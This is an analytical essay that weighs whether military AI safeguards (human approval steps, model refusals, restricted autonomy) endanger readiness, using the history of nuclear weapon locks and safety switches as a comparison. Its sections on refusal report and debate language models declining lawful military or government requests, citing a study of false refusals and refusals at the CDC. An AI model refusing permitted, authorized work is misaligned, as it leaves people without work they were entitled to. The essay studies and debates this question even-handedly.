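# What disputes over nuclear weapon safety devices can teach about military AI safeguards that delay or refuse

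## Nuclear surety and the AI safeguards compared with it

Nuclear surety is the American term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Its hardware includes locks that need a code and switches that keep stray electricity away from the firing system. Its procedures include the rule that at least two qualified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. For decades US commanders resisted some of the devices because a device that blocks an unwanted detonation might also block one the President has ordered. Military AI now draws a similar complaint about features that make a system wait for a person, decline a request or keep within set limits. How far does the nuclear experience help in judging a military's claim that such a safeguard will slow or stop it in war?

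"Safeguard" here means any feature that can delay, limit or block what a weapon or an AI system does, such as a combination lock or a tendency that a language model acquired in training.

### Always and never

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, is the official account of surety. A US nuclear weapon must detonate on its intended target when the President authorizes it, and must not detonate under any other circumstances. Insiders call this the "always/never rule".

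The department concedes in a footnote that the US nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of surety. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), an engineer's account from Sandia National Laboratories, defines it as safety, security and use control, and notes that the Department of Defense also includes reliability. The difference matters for the argument about readiness, which is a force's ability to act as ordered in the time available. If surety includes reliability, a lock that jams after a valid order is a failure of surety. Otherwise, the jam is a drawback of surety that others have to bear.

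The political scientist Peter Feaver called the rule the always/never dilemma. Scott Sagan took up the phrase in his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993), in a passage that Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Sagan wrote that political leaders wanted forces that could destroy a huge variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, even after a nuclear attack on the United States. They also wanted no serious accidents, accidental detonations or unauthorized use. He thought the leaders had asked the military commands "to do the impossible", and that the commands had done better than anyone had a right to expect, though worse than the public knew.

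The demands for "always" and "never" conflict because most safety features add a component that has to work, or a step that a crew has to complete, before the weapon can detonate as intended. The Department of Defense sets numerical limits for "never". Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of premature nuclear detonation must be at most one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and at most one in a million in a credible accident, such as an aircraft crash. A dud would meet both limits, so they make sense only alongside a requirement that the weapon work.

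### Locks and accident devices

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. Crawford, in *nuclear safety*, a newsletter essay based on unclassified material, describes several early models as briefcases with a row of dials inside. The operator connected the case to the weapon, turned the dials to the combination and pressed a button that sent the signal. Later versions hold the code in electronic memory and erase it after too many failed attempts. The people who handle a weapon today do not know its code, which the national command authority must send them as part of the order to attack. Crawford says the United States maintains so many separate ways of sending messages because a locked weapon cannot be used without one. The lock can therefore delay an ordered attack if the code arrives late, or prevent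 it if the code never arrives.

Other devices guard against accidents such as fires and lightning strikes, which involve no intent. A barrier keeps electrical energy out of the firing system. Energy can pass through it only by way of switches called stronglinks, each of which opens only for its own unique signal, a long pattern of pulses that no natural event is likely to imitate. One pattern must come from a person, and another usually comes from a sensor that recognizes the weapon's proper flight path. Engineers pair the stronglinks with weaklinks, parts that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fail early under heat or crushing. In a burning aircraft, the weaklink fails before the stronglink does, so the weapon can no longer detonate by the time its barrier opens.

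Donnell explains why a sensor alone is not enough. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out of it. An accidental drop like this exposes a bomb to essentially the same conditions as a deliberate one, so the bomb must also receive a signal that only a person would send.

An accident device needs no secret, because its job is to distinguish a human act from a natural event. A lock has to distinguish authorized people from everyone else, and it is useless once its secret is known. Locks are a form of what the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines as "use control", measures that allow authorized use while preventing or delaying unauthorized use.

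Locks gave commanders more reason to worry about readiness than accident devices did. A weaklink disables a weapon mainly when the weapon is already on fire or in pieces, and the department does not expect full reliability from it then. A lock has to be opened before any wartime use, including one the President has ordered. Accident devices still have drawbacks. A stronglink that receives the wrong pattern locks up and stays safe, whoever sent the pattern. Insensitive high explosive, which is hard to set off with shock or heat, is heavier and bulkier than ordinary explosive and does not fit every design. The Department of Defense acknowledges that designers weigh safety features against performance and that not every warhead has all of them.

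### Three safeguards in military AI

A human approval step requires an AI system to wait for a person's consent before acting. Anduril, a US defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can recognize targets, track them and fly the entire mission by itself. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", meaning a person watches and can intervene. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that once the drone has found a potential target, the operator must still decide whether to engage or abort. That puts the operator "in the loop", because the drone does not strike without consent. This is the company's description of its own product, so it is useful as an illustration of an approval step but is weaker evidence of practice in the field.

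The Pentagon's plans for such steps are less settled than its public statements suggest. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, covers an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine that anticipates systems in which AI starts the action and people monitor it. Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements can both be true because the official was describing current practice, while the doctrine concerns future systems.

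A model refuses a request when it declines to carry it out, either openly or by deflecting. For example, a language model might decline to tell a soldier how a terrorist group plans its attacks because the subject is terrorism, even though the soldier wants the information to defend a base. This is a false refusal if the request was lawful, authorized and within the system's intended use. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open refusals, in which the model cites safety or policy, from deflections, in which it changes the subject or gives only a generic reply. Deflection may be worse for someone in a hurry, who could mistake it for an answer.

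The problem is real, but its size is hard to judge from the results of FitzGerald and colleagues. They had US Army veterans write 221 realistic queries and put them to 31 public models. The most forthcoming model answered about two thirds of the queries, and the least forthcoming answered 1.5%. The veterans picked queries that a model was likely to refuse, so these are not the rates a unit would see in daily work. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds its own military models.

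Restricted autonomy means limits on the targets, places, times or actions that a system may choose on its own. The main US policy on it is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to complete its engagement within a period and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or seek more input from the operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only the individual targets or the specific group that an operator has selected. For example, the operator could select a particular formation of tanks, but not tanks of a given model in general.

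Just Security describes a case in which such a limit might restrict an attack. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for them one at a time. Under a cautious reading, the swarm would have to go home, or at least back to its operator, with enemy tanks still close by.

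The department already exempts some urgent defensive uses from review. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive waives that review for operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vessels and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select and engage only materiel. These rules may change, because a 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the department to review and update the directive within 90 days. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the Department of War have gone to court over the separate question of who gets to set such limits.

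For the person who depends on the system, a human approval step adds time, a refusal withholds an output, and restricted autonomy removes options. In practice, these effects overlap. A soldier can respond to a refusal by rephrasing the question or asking a colleague, in which case the main loss is time. If a weapon prompts its operator for instructions when it reaches the edge of its permitted area, the limit has become an approval step. If nobody is available to approve, an approval step amounts to a refusal.

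### The trade as an inequality

Every one of these safeguards, nuclear or not, prevents some uses that would do harm and gets in the way of some that people need. It pays when

(harmful uses prevented × cost of each) > (needed uses blocked or delayed × cost of each).

If a force needs an AI system 1,000 times and a safeguard wrongly blocks 2% of those uses, the force loses 20 uses. Suppose the safeguard also prevents 5 harmful uses. It is then worth having only if a harmful use is more than four times as bad as a lost one.

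Whether four is a high bar depends on the job. The safeguard easily clears it if the lost use is a report that an analyst can write by hand in half an hour and the harmful use is a strike on the wrong building. It may well not if the lost use is the interception of a missile on its way to a crewed ship. If the safeguard prevented one harmful use instead of five, a harmful use would have to be more than 20 times as bad as a lost one. The same arithmetic applies to delay, except that a delayed use counts as a loss only if the delay did some damage. An approval step that holds up all 1,000 uses and makes 20 of them too late does as much harm as a filter that blocks 20 outright.

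The Department of War already reasons in roughly this way. In the 2023 directive, the Department of Defense defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, and adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". In September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on defences against drones. It directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memorandum covers approvals to get equipment to the troops and does not change the rules for operating it.

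The terms are much harder to estimate than to write down, especially on the left side. Donnell counts 32 accidents in the history of US nuclear weapons in which high explosive detonated or burned, or radioactive material escaped. None of them produced even a partial nuclear detonation, but nobody can tell from the record how many would have done so without safety devices. Some of the accidents happened before engineers had developed the stronglink and weaklink approach, so cruder protections or luck may be part of the explanation. Blocked uses are easier to notice because each one frustrates someone who can report it. A tally of complaints will therefore tend to make a safeguard look worse than it is.

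The inequality also adds up losses as if they were independent. Twenty lost uses spread over a year would be a nuisance, but twenty in the first hour of an attack could decide the battle, and an average would then greatly understate the harm from each. Losses could cluster this way if every unit relies on the same model and it declines the same request everywhere.

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about what to include in it, and they hold three views. The first is that safeguards that delay or refuse endanger readiness because war now moves too fast for them. Hegseth told troops on 30 September 2026 that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The second is that the nuclear record favours safeguards, because commanders raised the same objection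 to nuclear locks, and the United States fitted the locks and kept its deterrent. The third is that the comparison misleads, because military AI consists of many systems that fail often and in small ways, whereas nuclear surety was developed to prevent a single catastrophe from ever happening.

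## The case that safeguards which delay or refuse endanger readiness

Hegseth had ordered the department to act on the view that safeguards endanger readiness almost nine months before he spoke about the pace of war. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum to senior Pentagon leaders and commanders. Hegseth calls military AI a race, writes that "speed wins", and tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it intend. Hegseth is comparing much the same things as the inequality above, and he says which is greater without estimating either.

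Most of his orders about speed concern how fast the department adopts AI, not how fast it fights. He wants the newest models in troops' hands within 30 days of their public release. A new Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement not set by statute, and he lists testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" must be removed. None of this shows that an approval step loses battles, since a force could adopt a system in a month and still require a person to approve every shot.

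The memorandum also describes a project closer to combat, called Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. If agents work throughout that chain, a model that pauses for confirmation or refuses a request could delay an operation at many points.

Hegseth discusses "Responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He rejects models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and says the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to add "any lawful use" language to all the department's contracts for AI services, so that suppliers let the military use their AI for every lawful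 purpose. Defense One (2026) read this as holding AI to the same legal standard that the department applies to force in general, and no stricter one.

The clause removes limits that a supplier writes into a contract, but not those set by law. It also doesn't change how a model is trained, so a company could sign it and still deliver a model that declines lawful requests. Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's AI work, also objects to that. He said on CNBC that the department could not have a company's policy preference "baked into the model", according to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*.

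### Dependence and the private veto

Michael's main argument is that if a company restricts its models, forces may "get used to how those models work" and then, in an urgent situation, find that "we're prevented from using it". CBS News' *What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon feud* reports the remark, which he made at an event in February 2026.

Michael's alarm dates from the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Afterwards Anthropic asked Palantir, a contractor that offers Claude on its military software, whether the operation had used the model. Anthropic has called the inquiry routine, but Michael took it as a threat to the military's access. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, quotes him as wondering what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened for the next fight". Until shortly before he told the story in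 March, Claude had been the only model authorized for classified settings, so troops would have had no ready substitute. Michael mentions software outages alongside refusals, which makes sense because either would leave a soldier without an answer.

Michael also complained about having to foresee every need. In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), he said he had inherited 25 pages of terms from Anthropic, including a ban on using its AI to plan missile or bomb strikes, and then spent three months arguing through scenarios one at a time. In one scenario, hundreds of drones attack a base while its personnel sleep. There are too many for people to fight off, but an AI-assisted laser could destroy them. Anthropic agreed to an exception, but Michael said he could not predict every exception "for a three-million-person department", so he wanted permission for all lawful uses at once.

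The best-known scenario is a missile attack on the United States, which Michael put to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in December 2025. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration as saying that Amodei told him to check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the company's proposed contract allowed missile defence. Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm his account. Even by that account, Anthropic was open to some exception, so the dispute is over whether the military would have had the exception in advance or had to ask for it each time.

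The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, objects to the supplier having any such say. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The institute holds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. In O’Neill (2026), *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, its chief legal officer argues on constitutional grounds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public.

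This is a good argument about authority, but it has little to do with delay. It would still apply if Anthropic answered every call within a second. It would no longer apply if the department wrote the same limits itself, although they would slow an operation just as much. Officials tend to conflate the two issues. When an appeals court declined in April to suspend the government's exclusion of Anthropic, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the ruling "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News (2026) reported. Most of the rest of his post was about who holds operational control. The same court upheld the exclusion in September and found it reasonable to fear a refusal during active operations, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), though a district court had ruled for Anthropic under a different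 statute.

### Four claims inside the argument

Apart from the question of authority, the readiness case contains four claims: that delay loses engagements, that unpredictability prevents planning, that once a force depends on a tool, a late failure leaves it worse off than if it had never had the tool, and that an adversary without the safeguard gains an advantage. Any one of these could be true while the others are false, and they call for different remedies.

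A safeguard can lose an engagement through delay only if it lies on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the total response time, and the wait is longer than the time to spare. For example, if a base has 90 seconds between detecting a missile and the last useful moment to launch an interceptor, and tracking the missile and choosing a weapon take 70, a 15-second approval does no harm, but a 25-second approval makes the launch too late to protect the base. Even then, the delay matters only if approval couldn't have been given earlier, such as by authorizing the defence at the start of an alert to fire at anything that fits a set description. The objection about delay also applied to nuclear locks, because their codes might arrive too late.

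**Unpredictability.** Planners can work around a weakness if they know its size. If a weapon works 90% of the time, sending two gives a 99% chance that at least one works, provided their failures are independent. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports a senior official's complaint that the Pentagon could not work with a supplier if it had to negotiate individual uses, or if Claude unexpectedly blocked some. This is a serious obstacle only if units cannot find out beforehand which requests will fail. The unpredictability might come from vague contract terms, which lawyers can tighten, or from a model that reacts differently to small changes in wording, which testing can partly reveal.

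The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the department and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. But these tests can only sample the requests that a war will produce, and a second copy of the same model is a poor backup because it will probably decline the same request. That would be a common-mode failure, in which one fault in a shared component makes many systems fail together. The nuclear counterpart is the worry, which testing can reduce but not remove, that an added part such as a lock or a switch will jam when a crew needs the weapon.

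**Dependence.** Michael's argument can be written as a small sum. Let G be what a force gains when an AI tool works. Let D be what it loses when the tool fails after people have let their older methods lapse, compared with never having had the tool. If p is the chance of failure on an occasion that matters, the tool is worth having only if

(1 − p) × G > p × D, or equivalently p < G / (G + D).

If a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the force would be better off without a tool that fails more than one time in ten.

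So the argument depends on how large D is. D is large if nobody remembers how to do the work by hand and no other model is available. Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon's D was not small. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, he gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and the military went on using Claude in its war with Iran, as Ma reports. That suggests that losing Claude suddenly would have hurt the military, though we can't infer how much.

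Enemy jamming or the failure of a data centre, however, would hurt a dependent force in the same way as a refusal, and a force should prepare for those in any case. Michael drew this conclusion himself, saying he wanted all the leading suppliers on the same terms because "I need redundancy". Hegseth's memorandum likewise orders system designs that let the department replace components quickly. Anthropic promised to help with a smooth transition if the department dropped it, but that doesn't address a refusal halfway through an operation. A second supplier would help in that case only if its model accepted the request that the first one refused. The old fear about locks on nuclear weapons was similar. If the code never came, a force that had planned its war around the locked weapon would have nothing to fall back on.

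Safeguards that delay or refuse could give an advantage to an adversary that does without them. In a podcast, Michael said he needed a partner on autonomous weapons "who's not going to wig out in the middle". SecurityWeek links the remark to the military's effort to give drone swarms more autonomy to compete with rivals such as China. But an adversary gains only if it actually does without the safeguard and its weapons are better on balance as a result. A swarm that fires sooner but often hits its own side may not be better.

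Amodei argues that current AI is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and would put American troops as well as civilians at risk, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was at the centre of the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Google over military AI, similarly called large language models "not ready for prime time in national security settings" (Fortune, 2026). If they are right, the more cautious side may have the stronger case for now, but their argument concerns the models of early 2026 and weakens as models become more reliable.

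The argument that safeguards endanger readiness is stronger when it does not assume a reckless enemy. An enemy who knows that a drone needs permission to act can stop it by jamming its radio link. Nuclear locks were open to the same objection, because a lock gives an attacker a reason to begin by attacking the people who can send the code.

### The missile example and the critical path

The versions of the missile example allow very different amounts of time. The defence official in The Philadelphia Inquirer's report described an intercontinental ballistic missile, which takes roughly half an hour to reach the United States from Russia or China. Michael's barrage leaves 90 seconds. Telephoning a company in California would be foolish even with half an hour to respond, and 90 seconds would be too short to do it.

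In either case, satellites and radars detect the launch, and software combines their measurements into a track. The defence must then distinguish the warhead from decoys, choose an interceptor and calculate where it can meet the target. A person, or a rule that a person set earlier, authorizes firing the interceptor. Michael told Pirate Wires that AI might distinguish warheads from decoys and choose the weapon. A delay in either task would delay the interception.

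Neither job suits a language model. The inputs are radar and infrared measurements, and the system has to answer almost immediately, then update its answer as the track changes. A large language model produces its answer piece by piece, often over several seconds, and usually runs in a data centre. Engineers would normally use specialized software or a small model trained for that one purpose, which would not refuse requests on policy grounds. In the most likely design, the interceptor would therefore still launch even if Claude refused every request.

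A language model could matter more before the attack, by helping people write the defence's software or plan where to station interceptors. A refusal then might delay the work by hours or weeks, but engineers would have time to find another way. During the attack, a model might summarize reports for commanders, and a delay would not affect the interception if nobody had to wait for the summary. The example becomes realistic if the department lets a language model coordinate the other systems, deciding where to point each sensor and which target to assign to each battery. The interception would then have to wait for the model because the department had chosen to give it that role. Agent Network suggests a move in that direction.

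The contract could not have stopped an interception either. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the department and cannot see the department's prompts. An operator with 90 seconds left could have used Claude and dealt with any legal dispute afterwards. The policy would have its effect much earlier, when a programme manager decides whether to build a system on a model whose terms might forbid the job. That effect does harm readiness, and it may explain why an official told Albergotti that "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." The missile example supports that complaint fairly well, but it is much weaker evidence that a refusal by Claude would leave the country undefended.

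### Final decisions and the work before them

A common reply is that officials themselves promise to keep people in charge. In February 2026 the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the war with Iran, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. If the military accepts a human decision just before it fires, it can't also claim that waiting for a person always endangers readiness.

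Michael would make an exception for missile defence. He argues that Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield partly in orbit, must be automated because people could not see, target and shoot a missile in the 90 seconds available. But exempting one kind of defence is a much narrower demand than ending approval steps.

The counterargument is that the final decision is only a small part of the work. Before anyone can approve a strike, someone has to find the target, check it and plan the attack. If the target moves, a delay in any of these steps also delays the strike. Cooper, whose forces had hit more than 5,500 targets in Iran by the time he spoke, also said that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds.

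A refusal during planning can harm readiness far more than a human approval step at the end. Suppose an AI model cuts an analysis from six hours to ten seconds. If an officer spends five minutes checking the result, the force keeps more than 98% of the time it saved. If the model refuses and no other tool can do the job, the analysis takes six hours again, and a mobile missile launcher may have driven away by then.

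The government has offered little evidence of how often that happens. The refusals its lawyers repeatedly cited in court happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using Anthropic's commercial model instead of the one for national security work. They are evidence that a model can hinder legitimate government work, but weak evidence of how often military planners would face the same problem.

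## The case that the nuclear record favours safeguards despite objections

US commanders made most of these arguments against nuclear safeguards decades ago. They said the devices would slow a response, make weapons less reliable, take money from new weapons and show distrust of the officers in charge. The case for safeguards is that the United States fitted many of the devices anyway and kept its deterrent, so when a military complains that a safeguard harms readiness, it should usually improve the safeguard rather than do without it.

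The history supports a weaker version of that claim. The services won some of these arguments outright, resisted for about twenty years in others, and were right about at least one device.

### Four objections and what became of them

The objection that safeguards cause delay prevailed at first. In the early 1950s crews kept a bomb's nuclear material separate until shortly before use, so a crash could not set off a nuclear explosion. Weaver writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the demand for readiness and reliability led in the late 1950s to a sealed design with the nuclear material already inside. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also pressed to take the weapons out of civilian custody and scrap the slow procedures for releasing them. By 1959, Eric Schlosser writes in *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear weapon accidents, the services had custody of all the hydrogen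 bombs stored at their own bases. They had removed a slow safeguard, and engineers spent the next three decades trying to make up for it with switches.

In the late 1950s, Sandia's engineers wanted to add flight sensors to missile warheads. The Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable, because it was one more part that could fail. The Army eventually lost the argument, and such sensors are now usual.

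The fear that safety devices would stop weapons from working when needed was sound. Schlosser reports that the batteries in early PALs tended to run down without warning, after which nobody could unlock the weapon. In the mid-1960s, a safety mechanism in the W47, a warhead for submarine missiles, worked so badly that there was almost no confidence the warhead would explode. The Livermore laboratory spent four years trying to repair the mechanism before the Navy had to replace every warhead. Any argument that the nuclear record favours safeguards has to account for the W47.

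Cost mattered most for weapons already in service. The Defense Nuclear Agency, a Pentagon body, warned that retrofits would probably leave less money for future weapons. According to Schlosser, the White House budget office estimated that retrofitting the Air Force's two most common bombs would cost $360 million, in a decade when the Air Force planned to spend at least $10 billion on putting cruise missiles on its B-52s. The Pentagon agreed in 1979 to schedule some retrofits, provided they did not interfere with buying new weapons. Work on one of the two bombs, the Mark 28, began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out.

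Locks were a more sensitive issue because they implied that an officer might fire without orders. Jack Howard of Sandia remembered showing a prototype PAL to military officers, who told him it was an interesting solution to a problem they did not have. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, resisted locks in its bombs for almost twenty years, and the Navy resisted locks for longer. In 1990 a submarine crew needed an outside order to launch, but could physically launch without an outside code. Mello (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, mentions plans to add locks to submarine missiles too.

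### From the 1962 order to the 1990 reviews

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links (PALs) for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, whether US or allied forces held them. The Joint Chiefs had argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". Kennedy overruled them only for those weapons, which is why the bombers and submarines could go without locks for so long. Locks took more than 33 years to spread across the arsenal, counting from his order to Mello's report of plans for the submarines.

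The United States strengthened its protections against nuclear weapon accidents after a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 and burned, scattering plutonium over the ice. A similar crash had contaminated farmland at Palomares, Spain, two years earlier. The day after the Thule crash, the United States stopped flying armed bombers around the clock. Less than two months later, Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, set numerical limits on the risk of accidental detonation that still apply.

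Two of Walske's limits are the ones given earlier for normal conditions and for accidents. The third concerns the ordinary explosive around the nuclear material. If it goes off at any single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. Walske added that the nuclear design itself had to provide this protection, without a separate safing device.

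Officials had quoted odds before, but they were hard to interpret. Bill Stevens, the first head of Sandia's nuclear safety department, recalled that "one in a million" often came without a unit. If it meant one in a million per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 weapons had about a 1% chance of an accidental detonation. In an earlier Pentagon study that Weaver describes, the acceptable limit was one accidental explosion of an atomic bomb in 125 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one such explosion within 30 years would be about one in five.

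Some agencies also multiplied the chance of a detonation in an accident by the chance that the accident would happen at all. Suppose a weapon has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident during its life, and a one in 1,000 chance of detonating if the accident happens. The combined chance is one in a million. But Walske's limit of one in a million applies once the accident has begun, so the weapon exceeds it by a factor of 1,000, and agencies could no longer meet the standard by predicting fewer accidents.

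Sandia answered in 1972 with enhanced nuclear detonation safety, or ENDS, which combines the barrier, stronglinks and weaklinks described earlier. A congressional panel under the physicist Sidney Drell explains the arithmetic in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). Tests gave confidence that one stronglink would fail in fewer than one accident in 1,000, so two would both fail in fewer than one in a million, provided their failures were independent. If some overlooked cause, such as an unusual fire, defeated both links in one accident out of 10,000, the true risk would be about a hundred times the one-in-a-million limit. The panel conceded that nobody can confirm such small risks for every contingency.

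The new designs reached the stockpile slowly. The table measures time from the 1968 standards. Its last row draws on *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2013), a summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and the Union of Concerned Scientists of a meeting of weapon designers, officials and independent experts.

| Year | Step | Years after the standards |
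|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Sandia develops ENDS | 4 |
| 1977 | The first bomb with ENDS enters service | 9 |
| 1979 | The first bombs with both ENDS and insensitive explosive enter service | 11 |
| 1984 | Work begins on modifying older weapons | 16 |
| 1990 | 52% of the stockpile has ENDS and 25% has insensitive explosive | 22 |
| 2013 | All seven warhead types have ENDS and four have insensitive explosive | 45 |

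So the lag from standard to first fielding was nine years for the electrical system, and after 22 years nearly half of the stockpile still fell short. (The 45 years in the last row is an upper limit, since the last weapons without ENDS left service some time before 2013.)

Much of the delay involved weapons that engineers already knew were deficient. The SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile carried by bombers, had a warhead without ENDS. From 1974 on, people inside the weapons programme warned that a fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber beside the runway, could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear detonation. In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but the wind blew the flames away from the weapons.

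A presidential task group under William Clark complained in 1985 that engineers had identified ways in 1973 to make the stockpile safer, but the government did not begin modifying weapons until 1984. In 1988 a review for the Department of Energy, led by the security consultant Gordon Moe, called the potential for an accident "unacceptably high" until officials dealt with the open problems. Moe briefed officials around Washington, but the missiles stayed on the bombers.

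It took two more years to get the SRAM-A missiles off the alert bombers. Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia vice president who had campaigned for retrofits since 1974, got half an hour with Senator John Glenn when Glenn visited the laboratory in 1989. Glenn took the matter to the Secretary of Energy, James Watkins, who raised it with the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, which led to another study. In May 1990 Congress held hearings and The Washington Post published a series of articles on the problem. On 8 June, 16 years after the first warnings, Cheney took the missiles off the bombers.

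That December, Drell's panel told the House Armed Services Committee that the country had for too long kept weapons that failed the 1968 criteria, and that there was no technical reason to further delay fitting ENDS to every weapon. It also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that any dispute would require evidence that a system was safe, not just a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

### What moved the services

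People who find this history encouraging usually want to know why it went well. Five explanations have some supporting evidence, though it is much stronger for some than for others.

The numerical requirement clearly influenced design. The House Armed Services Committee panel, whose members were in a good position to judge, credited the 1968 standards with stimulating two decades of work on safer weapons. The panel did not claim that the standards got old weapons out of service, and 48% of the stockpile still lacked ENDS in 1990, which suggests that the standards did not have that effect.

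Engineers inside the nuclear weapons programme had more effect on new weapons than on those already in service. Schlosser writes that Peurifoy refused to sign the release of any new bomb or warhead without modern safety devices, and that a weapon could not enter the stockpile without his signature. His refusal is a documented cause of the devices' adoption, though Schlosser relied heavily on interviews with Peurifoy himself. Peurifoy had no such power over weapons that the services already held. His superior, Glenn Fowler, wrote to Washington in 1974 to recommend retrofitting or retiring several types, and the government responded by commissioning studies.

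Outside panels with access to secret information changed institutions. Congress created a Nuclear Weapons Council after Clark's review, and a safety committee was set up under the council after Moe's. Drell's panel thought independence was essential because the existing safety groups had chairmen from the service that used the weapon and members whose careers depended on that service. Independence plausibly made the panels effective, but that is an inference, and Moe's briefings did not get the missile moved even though he was independent too.

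Civilian authority is easy to document in Kennedy's case because he gave an order against military advice, but Cheney's case is less clear. Drell's panel says that the SRAM-A came off alert "following public disclosure", which establishes the sequence but not the cause. Within about a year, Cheney was subject to several possible influences: the press, the hearings, Watkins and the fading Soviet threat.

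The last explanation is that the services accepted devices that placed little burden on their operations. This probably explains more of the record than any of the others, and the services stated these reasons themselves. Peurifoy noted that the Air Force supported new safety devices so long as they required no changes to its current aircraft, no extra steps for crews and no Air Force money. He worked within those terms. When the Strategic Air Command finally agreed to locks, Sandia had to build new control boxes for the cockpits, and Peurifoy quietly had the generator for the stronglink's unique signal built into the same boxes.

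Insensitive explosive could not be added without reducing performance, because it has only about two thirds of the energy of ordinary explosive per pound. For the Trident II submarine missile, the House Armed Services Committee panel calculated that the Navy would have to accept a modest cut in the yield of each warhead, a loss of perhaps 10% of the range, or seven warheads instead of eight. In 1983 the Pentagon chose the ordinary explosive, arguing that missiles at guarded bases and at sea ran little risk of the fires and crashes that threatened bombers. The Navy rejected the safer explosive again when it refurbished its W76 warhead, according to AAAS and the Union of Concerned Scientists.

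This complicates the case for numerical requirements. In 1990, twice as much of the stockpile had ENDS as had insensitive explosive. ENDS was a response to a numerical limit on nuclear detonation, while no such limit existed for scattering plutonium, the danger that insensitive explosive mainly reduces. The limit may explain the difference in adoption, but ENDS was also cheap and simple and had a two-year head start, and two devices are too few to separate these causes.

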